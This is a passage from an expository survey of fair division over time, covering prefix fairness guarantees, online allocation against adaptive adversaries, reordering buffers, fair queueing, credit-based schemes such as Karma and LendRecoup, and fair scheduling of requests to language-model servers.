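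The sequence has four light chores, then three heavier ones, then two that are heavier still. Each agent must do exactly one of the three middle chores, and the last two must go to different agents. To avoid a gap when those last two arrive, each agent must have the middle chore it minds least. But then no allocation of the four light chores keeps every prefix within the limit. For n agents, the construction combines such blocks for every group of three, which takes 37 chores for four agents.

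TPROP1 is still possible in these cases because it compares an agent's burden with its share of the total. A remaining chore can be small relative to all the agents' combined work even when it is much larger than everything done by an agent with a light load.

### Holding items back

All these results assume that the allocator hands out each item as soon as it arrives. Choi and Li relax this assumption with a *scheduling buffer*, which lets the allocator delay items for a limited number of rounds. For example, an administrator might postpone a computing job, or a manager might rearrange next week's shifts.

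A buffer of half the sequence is enough for TEF1 with any number of agents and any goods. The allocator can collect the items into two large batches, using round-robin for the first and the reverse order for the second. When the same items return every round, Choi and Li prove that a buffer of n/2 rounds is enough, however long the sequence is. Every n rounds supply one copy of each item for every agent, so the allocator can regularly return to equal totals. For eight laboratories sharing the same set of instrument slots each week, a four-week buffer would be enough.

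Buffers are useful only if delay does little harm. They suit computing jobs with loose deadlines better than fresh food or nights on a telescope, which cannot be stored. Choi and Li show that even with a buffer, some sequences have no allocation that gives every agent its full maximin share at every prefix.

### Which guarantee to ask for

The choice depends mainly on the number of agents, whether the items repeat and whether they are goods or chores.

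| Case | Guarantee to ask for |
|---|---|
| One recurring item with equal claims | TEF1, using round-robin |
| Same set of items, with the number of rounds a multiple of n | Envy-free totals, using rotation |
| Same set of items, where specialising matters | Proportional and Pareto-optimal totals, or envy-free ones if there are two agents or the length is flexible |
| Different items, two agents | TEF1, with each day also EF1 for goods |
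| Different goods, three or more agents | TPROP1 with approximate TEF1, or exact TEF1 in one of the special cases |
| Different chores, three or more agents | TPROP1 |
| Goods that can wait | TEF1 with a buffer |

Fairness at every prefix is worth some lost efficiency mainly when being behind does lasting harm or the sequence may end early.

With three or more agents, it is also worth checking whether the actual sequence has a TEF1 allocation before settling for TPROP1. The impossibility results rely on carefully constructed values, so many real sequences may have one. For a short list of items, a computer search can find such an allocation or rule it out, but given the hardness result, no known method is fast for every long list.

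## Allocating items when the future is unknown

With the two-agent method in the previous section, the allocator can give the first item to B only because it already knows what the next few items will be worth. In the *online* model, the allocator learns how much each agent values an item only when the item arrives, must give it to somebody at once and cannot take it back. The usual example is a food bank that receives fresh produce and has nowhere to store it. Most results for this model concern only the fairness of the final allocation.

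What an allocator can guarantee depends on where the values come from. Researchers study the worst case as a game against an *adversary*, an imaginary opponent who tries to make the result as unfair as possible:

- An *adaptive* adversary chooses the values of each item after seeing who got all the earlier ones.
- A *non-adaptive* or *oblivious* adversary knows the allocator's rule but fixes all the values before the first round.
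- In *stochastic* models there is no opponent, and the values come at random from a probability distribution.

The difference between adaptive and non-adaptive adversaries matters only if the rule makes random choices. If it doesn't, a non-adaptive adversary can work out every allocation in advance. Food banks have no real opponent, but past allocations can still change what charities value. For instance, a charity that receives a freezer may start to want frozen food.

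### How envy builds up

A natural rule is to give each item to whoever is more envious. Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations*, show how an adaptive adversary defeats it. After the first round, it always offers an item that is worth little to the more envious agent and a lot to the other. In this version of their example, a negative number means that the agent prefers its own bundle:

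| Round | Value to A | Value to B | Recipient | A's envy | B's envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | A | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | B | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | A | 1.3 | 2.3 |

From round 2 on, each agent prefers the other's bundle, and the largest envy grows by 0.9 every two rounds. Round-robin can fail just as badly. If items in odd rounds are valuable and items in even rounds are nearly worthless, one of two agents gets all the valuable items (Kahana, Segal-Halevi and Hazon, 2026, *Perpetual Fully Online Horizon-Free Approximate Fairness*).

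Benadè and colleagues also construct a trap that works against every rule. The adversary keeps track of how many items one agent is ahead. When A and B are level, the next item is worth 1 to both. When A is d items ahead, the next item is worth 1 to A but only

v_d = (d + 1)^r − d^r

to B, where r is a number between 0 and 1 that the adversary picks in advance. When B is ahead, the roles are reversed.

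With r = 0.5, the values v₀, v₁ and v₂ are 1, 0.41 and 0.32. If A gets the first item and B gets the second, B values its own item at 0.41 and A's at 1. B's envy is therefore 0.59, and it grows by that much each time the allocator repeats the pattern. Letting B go first in some pairs only makes A envious too.

The allocator can slow this growth by letting A get further ahead before alternating, because the difference between v_d and the next value shrinks as d grows. But a lead of d items creates envy of d^r. The best compromise is a lead of about √T items, where T is the total number of items, and B's envy at that point is already about T^(r/2).

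### How much envy is unavoidable

For n agents and values between 0 and 1, Benadè and colleagues prove that an adaptive adversary can force envy of order (T/n)^(r/2) for every r below 1. The exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, but the proof doesn't cover 1/2 itself, because setting r = 1 would make every v_d equal 1 and the adversary's strategy would no longer work.

Later papers state the bound differently. Goldberg and colleagues state it with r, while Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, and Elkind and colleagues give it as √T. That is slightly more than Benadè and colleagues proved, but a newer result by Kahana and colleagues justifies it. They show that under any rule, some agent can end up more than √T/(2en) below its proportional share, where e ≈ 2.72. An agent that far below its share must envy somebody by at least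 as much. For two agents and 10,000 items, the bound is about 9. This bound has the full exponent of 1/2 for T but is weaker for large groups, because it divides by n instead of roughly √n.

Giving every item to a random agent comes close to these limits. Benadè and colleagues prove that the expected maximum envy under this rule is at most of order √(T log T/n), provided that T is at least n log T. The worst an adaptive adversary can do is make every item worth 1 to everyone. With each item, one agent's envy of another then rises by 1 with probability 1/n, falls by 1 with probability 1/n, and otherwise stays the same.

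This bound divided by T goes to zero as T grows, which researchers call *vanishing envy*. Total envy can still grow, as it does in a lottery.

The allocator can get the same guarantee without random choices. *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (2018), the earlier version of this work, assigns each pair of agents a penalty that grows exponentially with the envy between them, and gives each item to the agent that keeps the sum of penalties lowest. The allocator must know T and the largest possible value in advance, and the guarantee holds only at the end. Kahana and colleagues give an example in which, after √T rounds, envy under this rule is still proportional to the number of rounds so far. Their own rule doesn't require that information. After every round t, it keeps each agent's shortfall from its proportional share within order √(t log n/n) times the value of the most valuable item the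 agent has missed. If agents care less about older rounds, this limit stops growing with time.

Keeping envy low can make allocation less efficient. Random allocation doesn't depend on who wants each item, and Benadè and colleagues prove that no rule with vanishing envy can guarantee much better efficiency, even against a non-adaptive adversary. For some sequences of items, a different allocation would give every agent almost n times as much value. Giving each item to whoever values it most is efficient but can be very unfair. For example, if A values every item at 1 and B values every item at 0.5, A gets them all.

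### When the values do not react

Against a non-adaptive adversary, an algorithm that makes random choices can keep envy much lower than √T. Halpern and colleagues prove this using *discrepancy theory*, which studies how to sort things into groups whose totals stay close. They treat each item as a list of n numbers, one for each agent's value, and sort the lists into n groups as they arrive. If the groups' totals are close in every position, each agent values all n bundles about equally, so no agent has much envy.

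They prove that, for a fixed number of agents, a suitable random rule keeps envy within order √(log T) throughout the sequence with high probability. For a million items, √T is 1,000 and √(log T) is about 3.7, although both bounds also have constant factors. Choosing recipients uniformly at random doesn't achieve this bound, because it produces envy of order √(T/n) when every item is worth 1 to everyone.

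The proof represents each value sequence an adversary might choose as a path through a huge tree. It shows that the allocator can pick a recipient at every branch so that envy stays low along every path. The allocator then randomises over such plans. The proof mainly establishes that low envy is possible, rather than giving a practical procedure for achieving it.

For every r below 1, the adversary can force envy of order (log T)^(r/2) with probability at least 1/T. The paper's abstract rounds this lower bound to √(log T), so this exponent, too, is easy to misstate.

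Envy is even easier to avoid when values are random. If all values are independent draws from one distribution, giving each item to the agent who values it most usually leaves nobody envious once T is large enough. How large depends on the distribution, and for any given T some distributions still lead to envy of order √T. Halpern and colleagues therefore reserve roughly the last √T·log T items, about 1.4% of the total when T is one million, to reduce any envy that has built up. They give these items mainly to agents whom nobody envies much. For any distribution, the final envy is at most c + 1, except with probability of order T^(−c/2).

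Two other results weaken the assumption that all values have the same distribution. Benadè and colleagues allow different agents' values for the same item to be correlated, as when everyone prefers fresh fruit to tins. Their rule produces a Pareto-optimal allocation that is either EF1 or, with high probability, envy-free. *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items* (2025) lets the distribution vary from item to item. For each item, its rule samples some agents at random and gives the item to the one who values it most. In large groups with enough items, the allocation's total value is close to the highest possible, and the allocation is envy-free with high probability.

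### Guaranteeing part of a fair share

Since envy can always grow against an adaptive adversary, researchers have also asked for something weaker. An allocation X of the items M is *α-PROP1* if every agent i can reach a fraction α of its proportional share with one extra item:

vᵢ(Xᵢ ∪ {g}) ≥ α · vᵢ(M)/n for some item g outside Xᵢ.

Choo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division*, found that three natural rules cannot guarantee this for any positive α. One of them gives each item to the agent who has received the smallest fraction of its total value so far. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, proved that no rule can guarantee it, even if the rule makes random choices, knows how many items will arrive, and may add any fixed number of extra items instead of one.

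The proof tracks each agent's *slack*, the amount by which the value of its bundle plus its best missed item exceeds its required share. With two agents and α = 1, the required share is half the total. Suppose each agent has a slack of 0.3 and values its best missed item at 1. If both also value the next item at 1, the required share of the agent who misses it rises by 0.5, and that agent's slack falls to −0.2.

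To get both agents into this position, the adversary offers items that A values little and B values more than anything B has missed so far. If B gets such an item, A loses a little slack. If A gets it, B's slack is small compared with the value of the item it just missed. Further items reduce A's slack by at least a fixed amount in each cycle, until both agents have too little slack left.

The same trap works for smaller α but takes longer. Du and Sun (2026), in *Online Fair Division: Pushing the Frontier of Approximate Proportionality*, measure how much longer. They give a rule whose allocation of m items has an α of at least order 1/log(nm), and the corresponding guarantee holds after every round. They also prove that no rule without random choices can guarantee more than

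4n · log log m / log m

when m is large. Any fixed fraction therefore fails eventually, but not necessarily soon. For two agents, this limit falls below one half only when m exceeds 10²⁹, although another sequence might do the damage earlier.

Choo and colleagues show that if the values do not depend on earlier allocations, random allocation guarantees an α of order 1/log(n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee does not get worse as more items arrive. Neoh and Teh improve it by choosing at random only among the agents who want the item. If 100 charities share donations that each suit at most five of them, the guarantee can be larger by a factor of order 20.

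### What it helps to know in advance

The allocator can do much better if it knows just one number per agent in advance, the value of that agent's best item. The trap above then fails because it needs items that keep getting more valuable. Choo and colleagues used this information to guarantee α = 1/n. Du and Sun raised the guarantee to 1/2 for any number of agents, and Neoh and Teh independently reached 19/30. The table compares this information with the other kinds that Neoh and Teh discuss.

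| Known in advance for each agent | Guarantee for the final allocation of goods |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No fixed fraction of PROP1 |
| Value of its best item | 19/30-PROP1 |
| Total value of all items | PROP1, and also EF1 for two agents |
| All the values that will occur, but not their order | For many criteria based on fair shares, as good as the best known method with full information |

These guarantees hold against adaptive adversaries. Knowing only the best item's value is not enough to guarantee exact PROP1, since Du and Sun prove that α cannot exceed 1 − 1/33,152 even for two agents. It also does not help with EF1, since no positive fraction of EF1 can be guaranteed.

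Predictions of the best item's value don't have to be exact. If they are never too low and at most 25% too high, the method of Neoh and Teh still guarantees an α of 0.51 for ten agents, compared with 0.63 for exact predictions. A rule by Du and Sun guarantees 1/2 when the predictions are right and a value of order 1/log(nm) when they are wrong.

### Seeing the next items

An allocator might instead know exactly what is coming, but only for a limited number of rounds. With a *lookahead* of ℓ, it sees the current item and the next ℓ. An allocator that sees the whole sequence can always give two agents a TEF1 allocation. But Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers* that a lookahead of m − 4 out of m items is not enough to guarantee this, even if the items have only three different values.

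With six items and a lookahead of two, the allocator sees three items at the start. They have the same values for both agents, so it makes no difference yet who gets the first. The adversary waits for this choice before it fixes the last three items. If A gets the first item, the sequence continues like this:

| Item | Value to A | Value to B | Who can get it under TEF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A or B (A gets it) |
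| 2 | 3 | 3 | Only B |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Only A |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | Only B |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | Only A |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Neither |

Just before the last item is allocated, A values its own bundle at 7 and B's at 12, while B values its own at 6 and A's at 13. Whoever does not get the last item would still envy the other even if one item worth 9 were removed from the other's bundle. If B had received the first item instead, the two could have continued taking turns, and neither would have envied the other after item 5.

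Longer sequences work the same way if the added items go in the middle and are worth 3 to both agents. With 1,000 items, an allocator that sees the first 997 before round 1 can still make a mistake in that round that no later allocation can repair.

### Holding items back

A *reordering buffer* helps more than lookahead because it lets the allocator postpone a decision. It holds a limited number of items, each for as long as necessary, whereas Choi and Li's buffer in the previous section can delay any number of items but only for a limited time.

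Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues show that if each of n agents uses at most k different values, a buffer of (n − 1)k items is enough for TEF1, however long the sequence is. For example, if five charities rate every donation from 1 to 4, room for 16 donations is enough for the food bank. The allocation is also completely envy-free after every n items, except near the end.

With two agents, the buffer holds k items, so k + 1 are available when another arrives. If the agents can each get a different favourite, the allocator gives them those items and creates no new envy. If both have the same single favourite, the allocator sets it aside and compares the remaining items. Each item set aside rules out one of the k values each agent could have for the rest. If k − 1 items are set aside, each agent must value the remaining two equally, so the allocator can give them one each.

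The method sets aside the items both agents want most. If nothing comparable arrives, an item may stay in the buffer until the end of the sequence, so the method suits equipment better than food.

A food bank can also collect donations during the day and allocate them together in the evening. *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* shows that allocating items in batches of b reduces the final envy to order √(T/b), ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the bound for single items is about √(T/n), batching improves on it only when each batch has more items than there are agents.

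### Moving items after allocation

An allocator that can move items between agents could keep the accumulated allocation EF1 by redistributing everything every round, but this takes up to about T² moves for T items. *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* reduces this to order T^1.5 for three or more agents, and proves that some sequences need on the order of T moves even if the allocator knows the future.

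*Fairly Allocating (Contiguous) Dynamic Indivisible Items with Few Adjustments* (Yang, 2022) gives a method that needs at most a constant multiple of kT moves, where k is again the largest number of different values any agent uses. For a fixed k, this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

The method arranges the items in layers. Each agent has one item in every layer except possibly the last, and likes it at least as much as anything in the next layer. This property also makes round-robin EF1. When a new item arrives, an agent who prefers it to its own item in the top layer swaps the two. Another agent in that layer may then prefer the discarded item to its own and swap as well. When no agent in the layer wants to swap, the leftover item moves down to the next layer. Every swap gives an agent a better item in some layer. If there are k different values, this can happen at most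 k − 1 times per agent in each layer, so four values and 1,000 items lead to no more than about 3,000 swaps.

This method never lowers any agent's total value, so no agent has a reason to resist a move. But it still assumes that moving an item costs nothing and that items don't lose value with use.

When each item has one price, the simple rule from the previous section needs neither moves nor knowledge of the future.

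### Taking turns when the participants change

In a car pool, the trips are all alike, but nobody knows who will ride next week. Ronald Fagin and John Williams published a rule for this in 1983. Everyone has a score, and the rider with the lowest score drives. As in the earlier car-pool example, each of k riders owes 1/k of a trip. Each passenger's score therefore falls by 1/k, and the driver's rises by 1 − 1/k.

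The table follows three colleagues for five days, counting a trip as six points to avoid fractions. They settle ties by drawing lots.

| Day | Riders | Driver | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | A, B | A | 1 | −5 | 4 |
| 3 | A, B | B | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | A, B | A | 1 | −5 | 4 |
| 5 | A, C | A | 4 | −5 | 1 |

On day 5, A drives for the third time although C has driven only once. A rule that counted only drives would choose C, who would then have driven on both days C came. C's fair total for those two days is 1/3 + 1/2, or five sixths of a trip. B is now five sixths of a trip behind and will drive the next time B rides.

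When exactly two of n people ride each day, an adaptive adversary can leave somebody at least (n − 1)/4 of a trip from a fair total, whatever rule the group uses. Scores, now in whole trips, change by half a trip at a time. Suppose the adversary always chooses two riders with equal scores. Whoever drives, one score rises by 1/2 and the other falls by 1/2, which increases the sum of the squared scores by 1/2. Either the scores grow without limit, or the adversary eventually runs out of equal pairs. If the pairs run out, all n scores are at least 1/2 apart, so the highest and lowest differ by at least (n − 1)/2, and one of those two people is at least half that far from a fair total.

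The lowest-score rule is never more than twice as bad as this. Let F(k) be the sum of the k highest scores. Under the rule, F(k) can rise only when the scores in positions k and k + 1 are equal, and then only by 1/2. When those scores are equal, F(k) is halfway between F(k − 1) and F(k + 1). Because the scores also add up to zero, F(k) can never exceed k(n − k)/2. Setting k = 1 shows that nobody is ever more than (n − 1)/2 trips ahead, and k = n − 1 gives the same limit for being behind.

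For nine people, the worst case is therefore between two and four trips, however long the car pool lasts. Envy over arbitrary items has no such limit, but here every trip is an equal burden.

Larger groups can do better with random choices if the list of riders does not depend on who has driven. Choosing the driver then means deciding who gets +1/2 and who gets −1/2, which is a case of the balancing problem that Halpern and colleagues studied. They cite a method by Kulkarni and colleagues that keeps all such totals within order √(log T) over T days with high probability. If the group knows the whole calendar in advance, it can keep everyone less than one trip from a fair total after every day by assigning each trip a person comes to owe to one of the days on which that debt builds up.

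## Handling changing demand and false claims

Most of the rules so far assume that every agent wants every turn, but real demand varies. Suppose a shared machine can do 10 units of work per round. A wants all 10 in every round, and B wants all 10 but only in even rounds. If the allocator divides each round equally among those who ask, A gets 10 in round 1 and each gets 5 in round 2, for totals of 15 and 5. If it also takes round 1 into account, it gives B all 10 units in round 2, and both have 10.

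The choice between these results depends on whether B should get credit for its idle round. If A and B bought the machine together, B lent A its half in round 1 and can reasonably ask for it back. But B lost nothing by lending it, since B had no work to do. A also asked for 20 units in total and B for only 10, so giving them equal totals meets half of A's demand and all of B's. Dividing each round equally meets 75% of A's demand and 50% of B's.

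Unlimited credit can also shut an agent out. If B stays away for 100 rounds and then wants 10 units every round, an allocator that equalises totals gives A nothing for the next 100 rounds.

### Fair queueing: no credit for idleness

*Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) presents a rule for gateways, the computers that forward packets of data between networks. Under first come, first served, a sender can take any share of the line by sending fast enough. An earlier proposal by John Nagle took one packet from each sender in turn, but this favoured senders with long packets.

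Demers and colleagues imagine a gateway that sends one bit from each active sender in turn, and they let R be the number of rounds it has completed. A packet of P bits gets a start number S and a finish number F:

S = max(F of the sender's previous packet, R on arrival)

F = S + P

The real gateway always sends the packet with the lowest finish number next. Each sender's total then stays within one maximum-sized packet of what it would have sent bit by bit.

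Because of the maximum in the first formula, B gets no credit for time it spent idle. Suppose B returns when R is 100, its previous packet had a finish number of 20, and its new packets are 10 bits long. The first new packet starts at 100 and has a finish number of 110. Without the maximum, B's new packets would have finish numbers of 30, 40, 50 and so on, and B could send eight of them before a packet from A with a finish number of 110.

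A returning sender may still need a quick response, for example when somebody types a command. Demers and colleagues let the gateway order packets by P + max(previous F, R − δ), where the setting δ is at least 0. With δ = 30, B's first packet gets the number 80 and moves ahead in the queue. Its finish number is still 110, so the next packet gets no such advantage and B gets no extra capacity in the long run.

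### Karma: credit for lending

Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, take the opposite approach for memory and processors that teams share over long periods. Each user has a fair share of f units per round, and the system guarantees a fraction α of it. In every round:

1. Each user gets (1 − α)f free credits and as much of its guaranteed αf units as it asks for.
2. The remaining units go one at a time to whichever user has the most credits and still wants more. Each unit costs one credit.
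3. If a unit comes from another user's guaranteed share, the lender earns one credit. The system hands out these units first, beginning with the lender who has the fewest credits.

Everyone starts with the same large number of credits, so that nobody runs out.

In the opening example, f is 5. With α = 0.6, each user is guaranteed 3 units and gets 2 free credits per round. In round 1, A uses its 3 units and borrows the other 7, so its balance changes by 2 − 7 = −5. B lends its 3 units, so its balance changes by 2 + 3 = 5. In round 2, each takes its guaranteed 3 units, and B also gets the remaining 4 because it has more credits. Over the two rounds, A receives 13 units and B receives 7.

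The guarantee limits how quickly B can use its credit. With α = 0, nothing is guaranteed and both end with 10. With α = 1, each gets its full share in round 2 and the totals are 15 and 5, the same as if the allocator had ignored the past.

Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma with α = 0.5 on recorded demand from 100 customers of Snowflake, a database company, over 900 one-second rounds. When the system divided each round fairly without counting the past, the best-off user received four times as much as the worst-off, compared with 1.5 times as much under Karma. Both methods used about 95% of the capacity. When users who had been claiming their full share even when they didn't need it stopped doing so, they had 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand met.

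### Credit only for what others used

When α is below 1, Karma's free credits also reward idleness that helps nobody. Suppose A wants 5 units per round and B wants none for two rounds. A uses only its own share, and B's share goes unused. In round 3, B wants 10 units. With α = 0, B gets all of them and A gets nothing, although A never borrowed. A has received 10 units after three rounds, but would have received 15 if it had kept its own share in every round.

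Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, propose a rule called LendRecoup that avoids this. If e is an agent's share and a is what it receives in a round, its credit c changes as follows:

new c = c + e − a

When demand exceeds capacity, the rule first meets each agent's demand up to e + c, so lenders can claim more than their share and borrowers less. If units remain, agents with the lowest totals relative to their shares get priority. When nobody wants some of the capacity, the rule counts it as allocated to agents using less than their share, so they earn credit only for units that somebody else used.

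The table shows A's and B's totals in the opening example and in a version where A wants only 5 units in round 1 and so borrows nothing.

| Rule | A wants 10 in round 1 | A wants 5 in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair queueing | 15 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| Karma, α = 0.6 | 13 and 7 | 8 and 7 |
| Karma, α = 0 | 10 and 10 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| LendRecoup | 10 and 10 | 10 and 5 |

LendRecoup repays B in full if A borrowed and otherwise repays nothing. Zahedi and Freeman prove that an agent who reports its demand truthfully never does worse under this rule than it would with only its own share.

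They compared the rules in simulations with 50 agents, 500 rounds and demand from Google's computing clusters. Each agent's share equaled its average demand. Under Karma, about 36% of agents did worse than with their own share alone, whether α was 0 or 0.5, although even the worst-affected agent typically lost only about 4%. No agent lost under LendRecoup, but totals relative to shares were less equal. The ratio of lowest to highest was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for Karma with α = 0 and 0.08 when the allocator ignored the past.

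### Sharing a language model

Companies that serve language models have a similar problem when many clients send requests to the same processors. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapts fair queueing to this setting. A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and the length of an answer is unknown until the model finishes it. The paper's *virtual token counter* therefore records each client's use as the work happens. A client's counter rises by 1 for each input token when the server accepts a request, and by 2 for each output token as the model produces it. The server always takes the next request from the waiting client with the lowest counter.

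When a client with no waiting requests sends a new one, the server raises that client's counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is already higher. If B returns with a counter of 2,000 while A is waiting with 10,000, B's counter rises to 10,000. Without this *lift*, B would have priority for the next 8,000 units, or about ten requests with 256 input and 256 output tokens each. A client whose counter is already higher keeps it, so leaving for a while doesn't lower its counter.

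If two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the difference in the service they receive is at most

2 · max(largest input, 2 · M),

where M is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory at once. In the main experiments M was 10,000, so the limit was 40,000 units however long the period lasted. Sheng and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee less than half of this if it keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request.

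They also replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with 27 clients. The service gap in the table is the sum of how far each client was behind the best-served client, counting only service they had asked for.

| Rule | Average gap | Largest gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Lowest counter, no lift | 324 | 750 | 778 |
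| Virtual token counter | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| At most 5 requests a minute per client | 84 | 144 | 340 |

The strict request limit produced the smallest gaps, but only by turning away so many requests that the server did less than half as much work.

Later systems change what the server counts. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) accounts for the computation that requests with the same opening text can share, and reports up to 2.87 times the throughput of the virtual token counter. *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of computing power, so it keeps one counter for what users experience and another for the resources they consume.

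In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that equal service over time can still mean long waits. Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on the wait of a client with no other requests waiting or running, but it is loose. With two clients, M = 10,000 and a server that always handles at least 1,000 units per second, the limit is 40 seconds.

Bali and colleagues instead compare how long each client waits with how long it would wait if it had its fair share of the hardware to itself. If a token would take d seconds in that case, their system, FairInference, aims to deliver it within d + δ seconds, where δ is a delay the operator chooses. The guarantee covers only clients who use less than their fair share.

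In a test with one heavy and one light client, the light client waited 3.2 seconds for its first token under FairInference. The wait was 28 times as long with the virtual token counter and 66 times as long without any fairness rule.

### Late joiners and unequal starting positions

A newcomer looks like an agent that has been idle since round 1, so equalising totals favours it in the same way. An allocator can deal with this by discounting old rounds or by choosing a better starting balance for the newcomer.

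Karma gives newcomers the average number of credits, the same as someone who has lent as much as they have borrowed. The virtual token counter starts them at the lowest counter among waiting clients. If the counters are 900, 1,000 and 1,400, a newcomer starts at 900, not at the average of 1,100. Sheng and colleagues note that any starting value between the lowest and highest counters preserves their limit on the service gap. *ServerlessT2I* (2026), a system for generating images, makes the same kind of adjustment for returning clients so that they don't gain an advantage from having been away.

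These methods ignore anything that happened to the newcomer before it joined. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, consider cases where the allocator wants to make up for an earlier disadvantage. Their example is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of phone calls each week. It wants mothers from different groups to end up equally engaged, so it favours those who start out less engaged.

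In their model of a single allocation, agent i starts with an initial utility bᵢ. The counterpart of EF1 requires, for every pair of agents i and j where j receives something,

bᵢ + vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ bⱼ + vᵢ(Xⱼ ∖ {g}) for some item g in Xⱼ.

Unlike ordinary EF1, this version is not always possible. Suppose A starts at 1 and values each of four identical items at 3, while B starts at 10 and values each at 10. If B gets any items, A needs at least three, because with two it would have only 7, less than B's starting 10. But if A gets three and B gets one, B has 20 and values A's position at 21 even after one item is removed. Giving all four to A makes B's envy worse. Boehmer and Kreisel prove that deciding whether an allocation satisfying this version exists is NP-complete in general.

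They therefore weaken the criterion and adapt round-robin to satisfy it. Only the agents with the lowest initial utility pick at first, and each other agent joins once everyone already picking has reached its level. In the example, A picks three items to reach 10, and then B joins and gets the fourth. When B compares bundles, it must disregard the items that A needed to catch up.

This approach needs a common scale for starting positions. It also gives agents a reason to exaggerate their disadvantages if the allocator can't check them.

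### How counting the past can reward false claims

If an allocator divides each round equally and ignores the past, agents gain nothing by lying about how many units they can use, because asking for too much brings only extra units they can't use and asking for too little can lose useful ones. Once past allocations affect priority, an agent may gain by hiding its demand now to get more later.

Suppose A, B and C share 8 units per round, and the allocator always favours whoever has received the least so far. This rule, *dynamic max-min fairness*, is the same as Karma with α = 0. The table compares what A gets by reporting its demand honestly with what it gets by asking for nothing in round 1.

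| Round | Agents who want 8 units | A is honest | A hides its demand in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | A and C | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | A and B | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | 9 | 10 |

By letting B have all of round 1, A keeps its own total low, which helps it against C in round 2 and gives it priority over B in round 3. But A has to predict the others' demand correctly. If B wants nothing in round 3 and A still wants 8, A gets 14 by being honest and 12 by hiding its demand.

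Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that under this rule an agent never gains by asking for more than it needs. An agent that asks for less can increase its total by at most 50%, and it can lose far more if it predicts the future wrongly. The proof assumes equal shares, enough credits for everyone and equal value for every unit up to an agent's demand. It covers only α = 0, while their main tests used 0.5. For a group of agents who collude, the limit on the gain rises to 100%.

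Zahedi and Freeman show that no rule can always repay lenders in the way they define, use all the capacity that agents want, make honest reporting each agent's best strategy and treat agents the same regardless of their names. In their proof, three agents have one unit each per round. An agent that wants 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3 units over five rounds gets 4 in total if it is honest. If it claims to need nothing in round 1, it earns credit for the unit it gives up and finishes with 4.5. LendRecoup offers the weaker protection that no agent can get more in the current round by lying about its demand in that round.

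Agents can also lie about who they are. Demers and colleagues point out that if a gateway gives each program an equal share, users will run several programs at once. If it gives each sender-receiver pair an equal share, a malicious sender can take more capacity by addressing many receivers. In credit systems where newcomers start with average credits, a user in debt can gain by leaving and returning under a new name.

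### Making agents choose which rounds to claim

The Karma results assume that an agent values every unit it wants equally. When values differ and only the agent knows them, the allocator also has to find out who needs the resource most. Counting past wins helps because winning now lowers an agent's priority later, which gives it a reason not to claim units it values little. *Quota Marketplace* (2026), a paper on allocating hardware for training AI models, credits Karma with encouraging users to ask only for what they value.

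Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, study the rule that favours whoever has received the least. Suppose n equally entitled agents compete for one item per round over many rounds, and each item goes to the claimant with the fewest wins so far. One agent's value for the item varies at random, independently from round to round, and the others cannot see it. Ideally, this agent would win the 1/n of rounds in which it values the item most. By claiming only in those rounds, it can expect more than half of that ideal value, whatever the others do.

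To see why, let w be the agent's final number of wins. It can lose a round it claims only to someone with no more wins than it has. Each of the other n − 1 agents can win at most w + 1 rounds from such a position, so at most (n − 1)(w + 1) rounds are closed to the agent. Since the others don't know which rounds it values, it wins one in n of the remaining rounds on average. Its average number of wins therefore satisfies

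w ≥ [T − (n − 1)(w + 1)] / n, and so w ≥ (T − n + 1) / (2n − 1).

If five laboratories share 900 nights on a telescope, each would ideally get the 180 nights that are most valuable to it. A laboratory that claims only on nights that good can expect to get at least 99 of them, or about 55% of the ideal value, even if the other four claim every night or work together against it. To recognise a good night, it must know how its own needs vary.

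When a system only counts wins, agents can report only whether they want the item in each round. An *artificial currency* lets them express how much they want it. Each agent has a budget of points that are worthless outside the system, and spending them in one round leaves fewer for later. The artificial payments of Guo, Conitzer and Reeves, mentioned at the start, are one example, and Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer use artificial currencies to adapt mechanisms designed for real money.

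In *karma* schemes (distinct from the system called Karma), agents gain points when they give way and lose them when they take the resource. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) studies contests between pairs of strangers from a large population. A driver who gives way to one stranger today can use the points against another tomorrow. Auctions with real money could also reveal who is in a hurry, but they would give wealthy drivers a permanent advantage.

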